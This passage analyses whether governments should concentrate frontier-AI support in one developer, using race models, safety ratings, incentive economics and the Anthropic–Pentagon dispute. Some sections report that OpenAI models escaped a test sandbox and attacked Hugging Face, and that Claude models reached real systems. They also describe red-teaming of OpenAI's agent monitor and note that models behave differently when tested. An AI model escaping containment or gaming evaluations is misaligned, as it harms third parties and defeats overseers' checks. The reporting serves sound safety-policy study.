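Even a modest subsidy of this kind is expensive. Halving Anthropic's computing bill would cost around $20 billion a year at its late-2026 rate of spending, almost six times the state investment that Korea outlined for its frontier project. A subsidy large enough to stop rivals from competing would cost far more, and private investors could offset it by giving those rivals more money.

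Jensen's own summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that simply changing a developer's costs is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about public support. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed could make private developers more cautious too, because a firm that credibly commits to going slowly relieves the pressure on everyone else.

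This doesn't really contradict Jensen and colleagues. Rivals are calmed when they know a project is slow and alarmed when a developer is getting stronger. The case for concentrated support depends on the recipient getting far enough ahead to have time for safety without giving its rivals a reason to hurry. The state could perhaps manage that if the recipient's promise to slow down were public and hard to break. Without such a promise, other developers would see the recipient only as a competitor with more chips.

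Even extra money for every firm has mixed effects in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It always brings AGI sooner, but it makes the outcome safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

### What careful behaviour by one developer achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) provides the most detailed numbers. It models the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new models to when AI outperforms the best human experts in every field. Three American developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers.

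Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all of them stand to gain, but each considers only the risk it adds when deciding how fast to go.

In the racing scenario, each developer puts half its computing power into capability research, the whole period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other figures in the table are outputs that depend on them.

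| Arrangement | Computing power spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 5% | 75.0% |
| They race, but must spend more on safety | 25% | 53.6% |
| They spend the same on safety and coordinate their speed | 25% | 4.1% |

Requiring developers to devote a share of their computing power to safety helps less than one might expect, because they take that computing power from their customers and race harder. Their research share rises from 50% to 75%. Coordination works so well because it slows all developers at once, so none falls behind the others.

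The last figure depends on a drastic slowdown, though. When coordinated developers spend 5% on safety, they put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, and the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, but it is 47% if coordination can delay progress by at most a year.

In Gan's comparison, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan keeps the total danger at a given speed the same however many developers there are, so the increase comes entirely from their incentives. Each newcomer is another rival to beat, and each developer counts a smaller part of the danger as its own.

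Gan doesn't model a subsidy to one developer, but one of the cases is similar. If a single developer slows to the coordinated pace and its two rivals remain free to choose, the rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, but that reduction is little more than a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve. A state that paid one of three equal developers to be as careful as possible could expect roughly the same reduction. The effect might be greater if the state paid the most dangerous developer, but a developer chosen for its caution is unlikely to be the most dangerous one.

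The risk also falls, from 75% to 49%, when arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize. A government could make speed matter slightly less by promising to buy from its chosen developer whenever the product was ready. That developer would have less reason to hurry, though its rivals would still be competing for every other customer.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, coordination lowers it to about 4%, so there is much less to gain. The model also doesn't let developers adjust their speed from month to month, and it leaves out foreign rivals.

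One of Gan's results counts against building up a leader. If every developer published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. In Armstrong's race, a tie is the worst case because either team can pull ahead by taking a risk. Complete publication would prevent this. But developers in other countries would also receive the findings, so any government would find it hard to adopt this policy alone.

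### What only an exclusive project could do

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought analyse a merger of all Western AGI projects, which would leave no rival Western developers to race against. If states instead concentrated their support in one developer, the race would continue, with that developer better equipped than its rivals.

Forethought is cautious about how much an exclusive project would gain, even on safety. Teams inside it could still race each other for resources and credit. Regulation could also slow competing developers without merging them, so it is fairer to compare an exclusive project with several well-regulated ones that have some reason to compete on safety.

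A government would need legal power to remove the competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct scarce supplies towards national defence. The government could take most of the computing power for its own project, which would in effect ban large training runs elsewhere without nationalising any company. Lawyers and policy experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

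An exclusive project would still need a way to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that it set danger thresholds in advance, require a positive case for safety before each new stage, and give a technically qualified board the legal power to block new training runs. The project's leaders should also be ready to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if they find they can't do so safely. A pause by an exclusive project would stop all frontier development in the country. A state could write the same conditions into its support for one private developer, but if that developer paused, its rivals would take the lead.

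### How China might react

A lead over domestic rivals is worth less if another country is close behind. For the United States, that country is China. Forethought points out that faster American progress could reduce racing, because a bigger lead would let the United States slow down later, when AI first becomes able to escape human control.

Concentrated support would not create such a lead, because rivals would keep their own chips and a few billion dollars of public money would do little to speed up the recipient. Pooling all the computing power of Western developers might create one.

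China would also respond. It might merge its own developers, perhaps faster than the West could, or try harder to steal model weights. Forethought also mentions a possible blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A merged Western project would have problems too, such as more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. Forethought thinks centralising would probably intensify the race between America and China, and would not greatly improve America's chance of reaching AGI first.

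Concentrated support would probably provoke a weaker reaction from other states than an exclusive project, though much would depend on how ministers described it. A safety-testing grant is hard to mistake for a weapons programme, but a package of secret data, military contracts and protection by the intelligence services would look like one from abroad, whatever its purpose. States respond to each other's progress in AI, as South Korea, an American ally, did after Mythos.

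The reasons a government gives for its support can also limit what the recipient can do later. If the public accepts the expense to help beat China, pausing will look like surrender. Forethought expects this to make slowing down harder when it matters most, even with a comfortable lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relays a similar warning that officials who fear falling behind could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

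Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, defeats its own purpose. If such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has strong reasons to prevent it from being built, so the race raises the risk of war. They say the race also makes loss of control more likely and endangers liberal democracy.

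Some researchers describe competition between states over frontier AI as a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by racing whatever the other does, each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. Agreement is therefore possible, but it needs reassurance. Public support for one national developer provides very little reassurance unless foreign governments can check what the money is for.

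### The Manhattan Project as a policy analogy

American officials have instead cited the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, as a precedent. In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

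In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks officials have paid too little attention to where these analogies fail, including the Manhattan Project one. She also thinks the American government needs more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race to finish first would leave it less time.

Gibbons does make one useful comparison, between an American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of a few AI companies, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model would come later, through the many people who use it, but the comparison rightly draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Concentrated support would give one of those executives more influence.

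The think tank CNAS (2025) objects to the analogy with the bomb project, which had a clear goal. AI has no comparable end point, since countries gain from it by using it across their economies and armed forces over many years. This also weakens the lead-time argument, because if the race is not won at a single moment, a state that wants its developer to stay ahead has to keep funding it.

American leaders feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against an all-out effort, because its experts expected the work to take three or four years and the war economy needed the resources elsewhere (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The United States was therefore in less of a race than its leaders believed. Governments should not assume that China has made a similar decision about AI, but they should find out how fast it is advancing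 before they spend heavily on a race.

The government ran the Manhattan Project in secret and had no private bomb makers to compete with. Even if the project were a good precedent for AI, a state could learn little from it about paying one commercial developer while others sold similar models to the public.

### Can one developer guard its weights better than several?

Security may be the strongest practical reason for a state to work closely with a developer. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that RAND, a research organisation, found that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights. Money alone doesn't solve this, because intelligence agencies hold most of the necessary knowledge about foreign spies.

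An exclusive project would leave thieves fewer systems to attack and would have more resources to defend them. But Forethought argues that a single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder, possibly before its defences were ready. It adds that a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Forethought expects one project's model weights to be harder to steal, but it also expects more capable thieves to try. On balance, an exclusive project might keep the weights from criminals and weaker states but not from China.

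If a state backs only one developer, the others still have model weights, and a thief can choose the easiest target. Whether this matters depends on the harm in question. Protecting only the leader does preserve its lead, since a spy who breaks into a weaker developer gets a less capable model. That matters a great deal in Armstrong's race, because a thief who copied the leader's model would eliminate its lead.

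The second-best model may be good enough for misuse. A group that wants help with a biological weapon needs only a model above some level of ability. If three developers have passed that level and the state protects one of them, the group could still try the other two. A state that fears misuse therefore has little reason to reserve security help for the developer it favours.

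## Can a state pick a safe developer and keep it safe?

A state that wants to back a safety-focused developer will have trouble identifying one, because it sees public statements and test results but only part of each developer's conduct, and every candidate gains by sounding careful. Even a developer that was careful when it applied may become less careful once it has the money.

### Telling careful developers from careless ones

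Adverse selection occurs when a buyer can't tell good sellers from bad ones and so attracts the bad ones too. In insurance, for example, the people most eager to buy a policy are often those who expect to claim. Two AI developers might publish the same promise to stop training if a model becomes dangerous, though only one would keep it. The other may even look like the better candidate for state support, because it used less computing power on safety and more on making its model capable.

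Evidence helps only if careless developers find it harder to produce than careful ones do. Suppose one developer in four is careful. If a share *a* of careful developers and a share *b* of careless ones can produce the evidence, the chance that a developer who produces it is careful is 0.25*a* ÷ (0.25*a* + 0.75*b*). The shares in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Careful developers that can show it | Careless developers that can show it | Chance that a developer showing it is careful |
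|---|---|---|---|
| A public promise | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| A good score on a known test | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| An expensive sacrifice for safety | 60% | 5% | 80% |

A state can't use a safety promise to distinguish between developers if they all make it. A sacrifice made for safety is strong evidence that a developer is careful, although many careful developers have never had occasion to make one.

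This kind of evidence gets weaker as the state offers more support. Suppose holding back a finished model for three months costs a careful developer $1 billion and a careless one $3 billion, because the careful one would have spent part of that time on testing anyway. If state support is worth $2 billion, only the careful developer gains by waiting. If it is worth $20 billion, roughly what it would cost each year to halve Anthropic's computing bill, both do. Concentrating support in one developer therefore makes it more profitable for careless developers to pretend to be careful, and harder for the state to pick a safe one.

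### What can change once the money arrives

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care after a deal, when someone else bears part of the cost and can't watch closely. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to stop AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. The team got only about 1% to 2%, according to a New Yorker report relayed by Tech Brew. No state paid for that pledge, but a developer would face the same temptation to fall short if a state paid for a similar one. A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing could divert $1.8 billion of it to other uses by delivering 2% instead of a fifth.

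The obvious remedy, paying for measured results, can backfire, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured results. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a bigger bonus draws effort away from the tasks the employer can't measure. When the unmeasured task is important enough, and the worker would do some of it without a bonus, it can be best to pay no bonus. In the standard example, a bonus for exam results may lead teachers to spend less time on what the exam doesn't test.

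Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff. It assigns 50 to how its models answer questions and 50 to guarding the weights and monitoring its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). A state then offers a bonus for scores on a safety benchmark, and the developer moves 30 people from the second group to the first. The scores improve, but only 20 people are left to deal with theft and loss of control. Korea's contest posed a mild form of this risk, since its benchmark measured only the answers of finished models.

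### How reviewers rate the leading developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered public documents and benchmark results and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each area from A to F, using their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

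Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, each a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. In "existential safety", the area closest to the fear of losing control, no company received a grade above D+ and six of the nine received an F, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary.

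These results are more useful to a state for ruling developers out than for choosing one. The gap between first and third is 0.65 points, and OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on risk assessment. Rankings also change quickly, and a programme of support might last through ten editions. Since the previous edition, xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh and Meta has risen from sixth to fourth.

The method also favours developers that publish a lot. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the reviewers could grade only what the companies had disclosed or others had found out. Openness is worth rewarding, but a developer with poor practices can still publish good documents. The reviewers warned that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leaders' reassuring public messages did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

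### Promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The reviewers want Anthropic to reverse that change and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

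The developers that retreated may still have been sincere. In Armstrong's race, a leader that insists on complete safety can lose to a less careful rival, so a promise to stop even if rivals continue may achieve little. But this weakens the case for concentrated support. If even the highest-rated developer will pause only when others do, and the state doesn't restrain the others, the state may be supporting a developer for a promise that never takes effect.

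All four companies also once banned military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A government that chose a developer in 2024 for its published rules would now be supporting one with different rules.

### Incidents that the developers themselves missed

The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to solve a test of their hacking ability. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents used an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they caused an outage in that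 system.

Anthropic began to check its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). It searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, staff found a fourth case, which dated from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

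OpenAI's models defeated the controls meant to keep them off the internet, which makes that case better evidence than Anthropic's of what models will do to complete a task. In Anthropic's four cases, an outside partner had built the tests, and Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Those cases show more about how badly a developer can misjudge its own safeguards.

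Neither case was simply a firm hiding what it knew. In June, Anthropic could have answered every question on a government application form honestly and still left out the January incident, because it did not know about it. It started looking because a rival had admitted to an incident of its own, and it found the fourth case because outsiders were about to read its files.

Counting incidents would also mislead a state, because Anthropic would have four on its record and a developer that never searched for incidents would have none. If the state awarded funding based on a clean record, every candidate would have a reason to search less.

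### An inspection from the inside

Outsiders with deep access can find more than a rating shows. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. They could read its code and documents and interview about a dozen staff. Their October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), describes a number of new weaknesses they found. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Finds Gaps in OpenAI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

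OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the inspectors in. A developer with worse monitoring and no inspectors would have had no bad news to report in October, so a state can use inspections to help choose a developer only if every candidate is inspected.

### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up those shares makes him more credible, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, his former employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared what comes next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

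Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This is unusually candid for a senior employee. A state that chose Anthropic for its caution would therefore be backing a developer that, by its own alignment science lead's account, does not yet know how to solve the problem.

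David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned a few weeks later after three and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), he described the company's method as trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and said the failures were growing with the models' abilities. He called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but said the company was rushing from one launch to the next. He said developers should learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep a single mistake from becoming a disaster.

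OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model because Astra had failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

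Resignations are a poor basis for ranking developers because they are most likely at companies that hire people who worry about catastrophe. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI had few safety staff who could resign. Former staff can still tell a government where to look, but a developer can make that harder by enforcing non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to speak ill of the company. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing one.

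### The developers' case that they have improved

The leading developers can argue that the events of 2026 made them safer. In its technical report, OpenAI plans stronger barriers around its research computers, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central team for incidents. It also says that the safeguards already in its products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, much of the remedy was to apply existing protections to internal tests, which is easier than inventing new ones.

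According to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic has added real-time monitoring, stronger isolation for tests and stricter controls on training. The index's reviewers also praised its commitment to outside audits and its openness about how it wants its models to behave.

Some of this evidence is hard to fake. OpenAI gave up a launch, and Anthropic kept Mythos from general release. Both published accounts of failures that embarrassed them, though OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long once Hugging Face had gone to the police. The rest is mainly the developers' own descriptions of their plans and measures. It is reasonable to believe that both companies are more careful than they were in June, but this doesn't show that either would stay careful for years with a government's money and less fear of its competitors.

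### Does the state want what a safe developer wants?

A state that wants safety struggles to find a developer that is honest about it. The state also has other aims, and a developer's caution can get in their way. The clearest case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

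On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites the appeals court's opinion for these dates.

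Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judges Katsas and Rao held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, and Judge Henderson dissented. Because the designations rest on different laws, one can remain valid even if the other is struck down.

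On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

The Pentagon's supporters argue that the armed forces need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) interprets the ruling as affirming this position. The court's majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government that misuses AI but can't remove Anthropic's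 management.

Anthropic replies that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic warns that if the ruling stands, American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

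The Pentagon can reasonably say that it shouldn't have to buy a product on terms it dislikes, but for that it needed only to let the contract go and buy from someone else. The designation also keeps Claude out of systems that contractors run for the department. Other developers can see from this that they can lose much more than one customer by setting a safety limit.

A government choosing a "safe" developer may favour one that accepts its terms. For example, a government that wants strong protection against stolen weights and runaway agents, but dislikes limits on surveillance, might pick a developer that provides those protections and allows the surveillance. The index's reviewers asked Anthropic for stronger safeguards on military use, while the Pentagon pushed it in the opposite direction.

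The other difficulty is that the developer may become dependent on the state. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth within two days because most of its business was elsewhere. A developer that relied on the state for its chips or revenue would find refusing much harder, and its promises would be only as reliable as the government's willingness to respect them. A later minister could also demand what an earlier one had promised never to ask for.

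### Which tests could support a choice?

No single piece of evidence can settle the choice, since a developer can game each kind to some degree.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | What the developer will promise in public | Rewrite the policy after the award |
| Benchmark score | How a finished model answers familiar kinds of question | Train the model for the test |
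| Expert rating | Broad differences in openness and planning | Publish more without changing its conduct |
| Share of computing power spent on safety | Whether resources follow the promise | Count ordinary product work as safety |
| Incident reports | Whether the developer looks for its own failures | Search less thoroughly |
| Delayed or cancelled releases | Whether safety ever comes before revenue | Give safety as the reason for a commercial delay |
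| Staff testimony | Conduct that the documents leave out | Silence staff or hire few who would object |
| Inspection of code, records and staff | How the safeguards work in practice | Prepare for the visit and relax afterwards |

The model itself can also spoil a benchmark result. Coxon told Axios that models now know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called a daily fact of the work. A model that behaves better during tests could therefore mislead both an honest developer and the state.

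Cancelled releases and inspections deserve the most weight. A developer that cancels a release just to look safe gives up real revenue, and inspectors can check its internal test results to see whether safety was the reason. They can also check how thoroughly the developer searched for incidents and trace where its computing power went. But an inspection announced months ahead measures how well a developer prepares, so inspectors would need to come unannounced, return after the award, and keep the right to read records from between visits.

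A state will find it easier to identify unacceptable developers than the best one. An inspector can establish that a developer has no working monitor or that it ignored a failed test. Predicting which of two serious developers will be more careful in three years is mostly guesswork, and a government that concentrates its support has to make that guess. A minimum standard is less demanding for officials, because they can apply it to every applicant and recheck compliance each year.

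## When does economics favour one recipient over several?

A government that can't tell which of two serious developers will stay careful might split its support between them. But each recipient then has to pay some of the same costs. Economists have studied this choice mostly for factories, aircraft and weapons. They judged the results by output, profit or speed, and gave safety no value in their theories.

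### Costs that one recipient pays only once

Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, according to Epoch AI. The research is largely a fixed cost, because it would have cost much the same with half as many customers. If three developers each spent $4.1 billion on identical research, they would spend $12.3 billion to learn what one could have learned for $4.1 billion. Real research overlaps less than that, so the saving from having one developer would be smaller.

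Hardware is expensive too. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $3.48 billion that Korea outlined for its frontier project would cover about 9% of the initial cost of one such centre, or about 3% for each firm if three firms split the money equally and each built its own.

Costs can also fall with experience, which economists call learning by doing. Suppose that every doubling of a firm's total output cuts its cost per unit by a fifth. A firm that expands its total output from one unit to eight cuts its unit cost to 51% of the original. If four firms make two units each instead, their unit costs fall only to 80%. According to the infant-industry argument, which builds on this effect, a state should shelter a new industry from foreign competition until it has learned enough to compete,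 provided the rest of the economy also benefits.

That is a reason to help an industry, but it favours picking one firm only if firms can't learn from each other, and AI developers apparently can. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

A government that gives three firms money for staff and chips is partly funding them to bid against each other for the same scarce researchers and hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered top researchers enormous pay packages. By May 2026 the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that cloud companies were on course to invest almost $700 billion in 2026 and were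 still not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

All this is a stronger argument for an exclusive project than for concentrating support in one developer. Rivals that are free to operate will keep funding their own research, and the favoured developer will repeat much of it at public expense. Concentrating support avoids this duplication only in a country where nobody else would try to develop frontier AI.

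### Can a subsidy drive out a foreign rival?

In the 1980s James Brander and Barbara Spencer gave governments another reason to back a national champion. Some world markets have room for only one profitable producer, and a subsidy might decide which country that producer comes from. Economists later applied the idea to Airbus and Boeing.

Suppose two developers, Home and Foreign, are each deciding whether to build a product. The figures are invented profits in billions of dollars, with Home's listed first.

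| | Foreign builds | Foreign stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Home builds | −2, −2 | 20, 0 |
| Home stays out | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

If Foreign has a head start, Home stays out because building alongside Foreign would lose it $2 billion. If Home's government promises it $3 billion to build, Home earns $1 billion alongside Foreign or $23 billion alone, so it builds whatever Foreign does. Knowing this, Foreign stays out to avoid a loss. After subtracting the subsidy, Home's country is $20 billion better off.

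The government has to commit before the firms choose. Spencer and Brander, in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, applied the same reasoning to research subsidies, which are closer to support for AI. In their model, the government moves first, and its promise lets the firm make a threat that would not be credible otherwise.

The result is fragile. If Foreign has lower costs and would earn $1 billion even with Home in the market, it has no reason to leave. The subsidy also fails if Foreign's government matches it.

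| Case | Home's profit | Foreign's profit | Gain to Home's country | Gain to Foreign's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy, Foreign has a head start | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Home's government pays 3 | 23 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| The same, but Foreign can make a profit beside Home | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Both governments pay 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

When both governments pay, both firms make a profit but both countries lose. Spencer and Brander reached the same conclusion about research subsidies. Each country has a reason to offer them, but the countries would be better off collectively without them.

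The best policy also depends on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that when firms compete on price rather than output, the best policy can be to tax exports. AI developers compete on price and on how much computing power they have booked, so a ministry could easily choose the wrong policy.

Frontier AI doesn't fit the favourable case well. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so a US subsidy that moved customers from one to the other would mostly move profits within the country. A Korean or Japanese champion would face American rivals that have already built their models and have customers worldwide. Giving a newcomer a few billion dollars won't make them withdraw. Even if they did, competition from open-weight models would hold down the profits the champion was supposed to win.

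### Nelson's case for parallel research

The case for several recipients starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so it can be worth trying more than one. Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at RAND, made this argument in 1961 with an example about a fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells the example.

A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design that needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish one of the best. The table's last column adds $1 million for each month the work takes, Nelson's figure for the cost of delay.

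| Prototypes | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

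In Nelson's air force example, a second prototype pays for itself because it often saves the air force from finishing a poor design. Three prototypes are best when delay is also taken into account. Nelson concluded that people should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

Scherer added the last row. Nelson had compared one prototype with several at once, but the air force could also build one, test it and start another only if the first was poor. This plan is the cheapest and slowest, and it becomes the best choice if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. The argument for parallel work therefore depends partly on being in a hurry. A government that would welcome more time before powerful AI arrives should give delay little weight, and might even count it as a benefit, while one that wants its careful developer to stay ahead has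 to give it much more.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel R&D efforts most clearly when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful because most of a developer's research spending goes on work other than the final training run. Many individual experiments may be cheap, so a state can afford to support many ideas, but supporting many complete developers would be expensive.

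### How much do extra attempts help?

If each of three independent approaches has a 0.4 probability of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The second approach adds 24 percentage points and the third about 14, but a fourth would add fewer than 9. RAND's researchers also found that the benefit of extra trials shrinks quickly after three or four, according to Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011).

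Independence is a strong assumption. The leading AI developers train models of broadly similar design on similar chips, so one mistaken idea could cause all of them to fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they share such a mistake and every approach fails. Otherwise, each approach independently has an 80% chance of success. Any one approach still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of three succeeds is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or 49.6%.

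An attempt may also need a minimum amount of money to be worth making. The next table gives the results for a state with $9 billion to spend.

| Cost of an adequate attempt | Attempts the state can afford | Chance of success if independent | Chance with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 3 | 78.4% | 49.6% |
| $4.5 billion | 2 | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| $9 billion | 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

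If an adequate attempt costs $9 billion and the state gives $3 billion to each of three firms, each will fail unless it can raise the other $6 billion itself. Even when $3 billion is enough to start, extra money may improve a team's chances. If each team has a 40% chance of success with $3 billion and their approaches are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds, so giving one team all $9 billion is justified only if it raises that team's chance above 78%. If all three rely on the same assumption, the threshold falls to about 50%. The case for a single recipient is therefore stronger when developers are similar, and a government that wants to fund several should look for teams that disagree about how to build AI.

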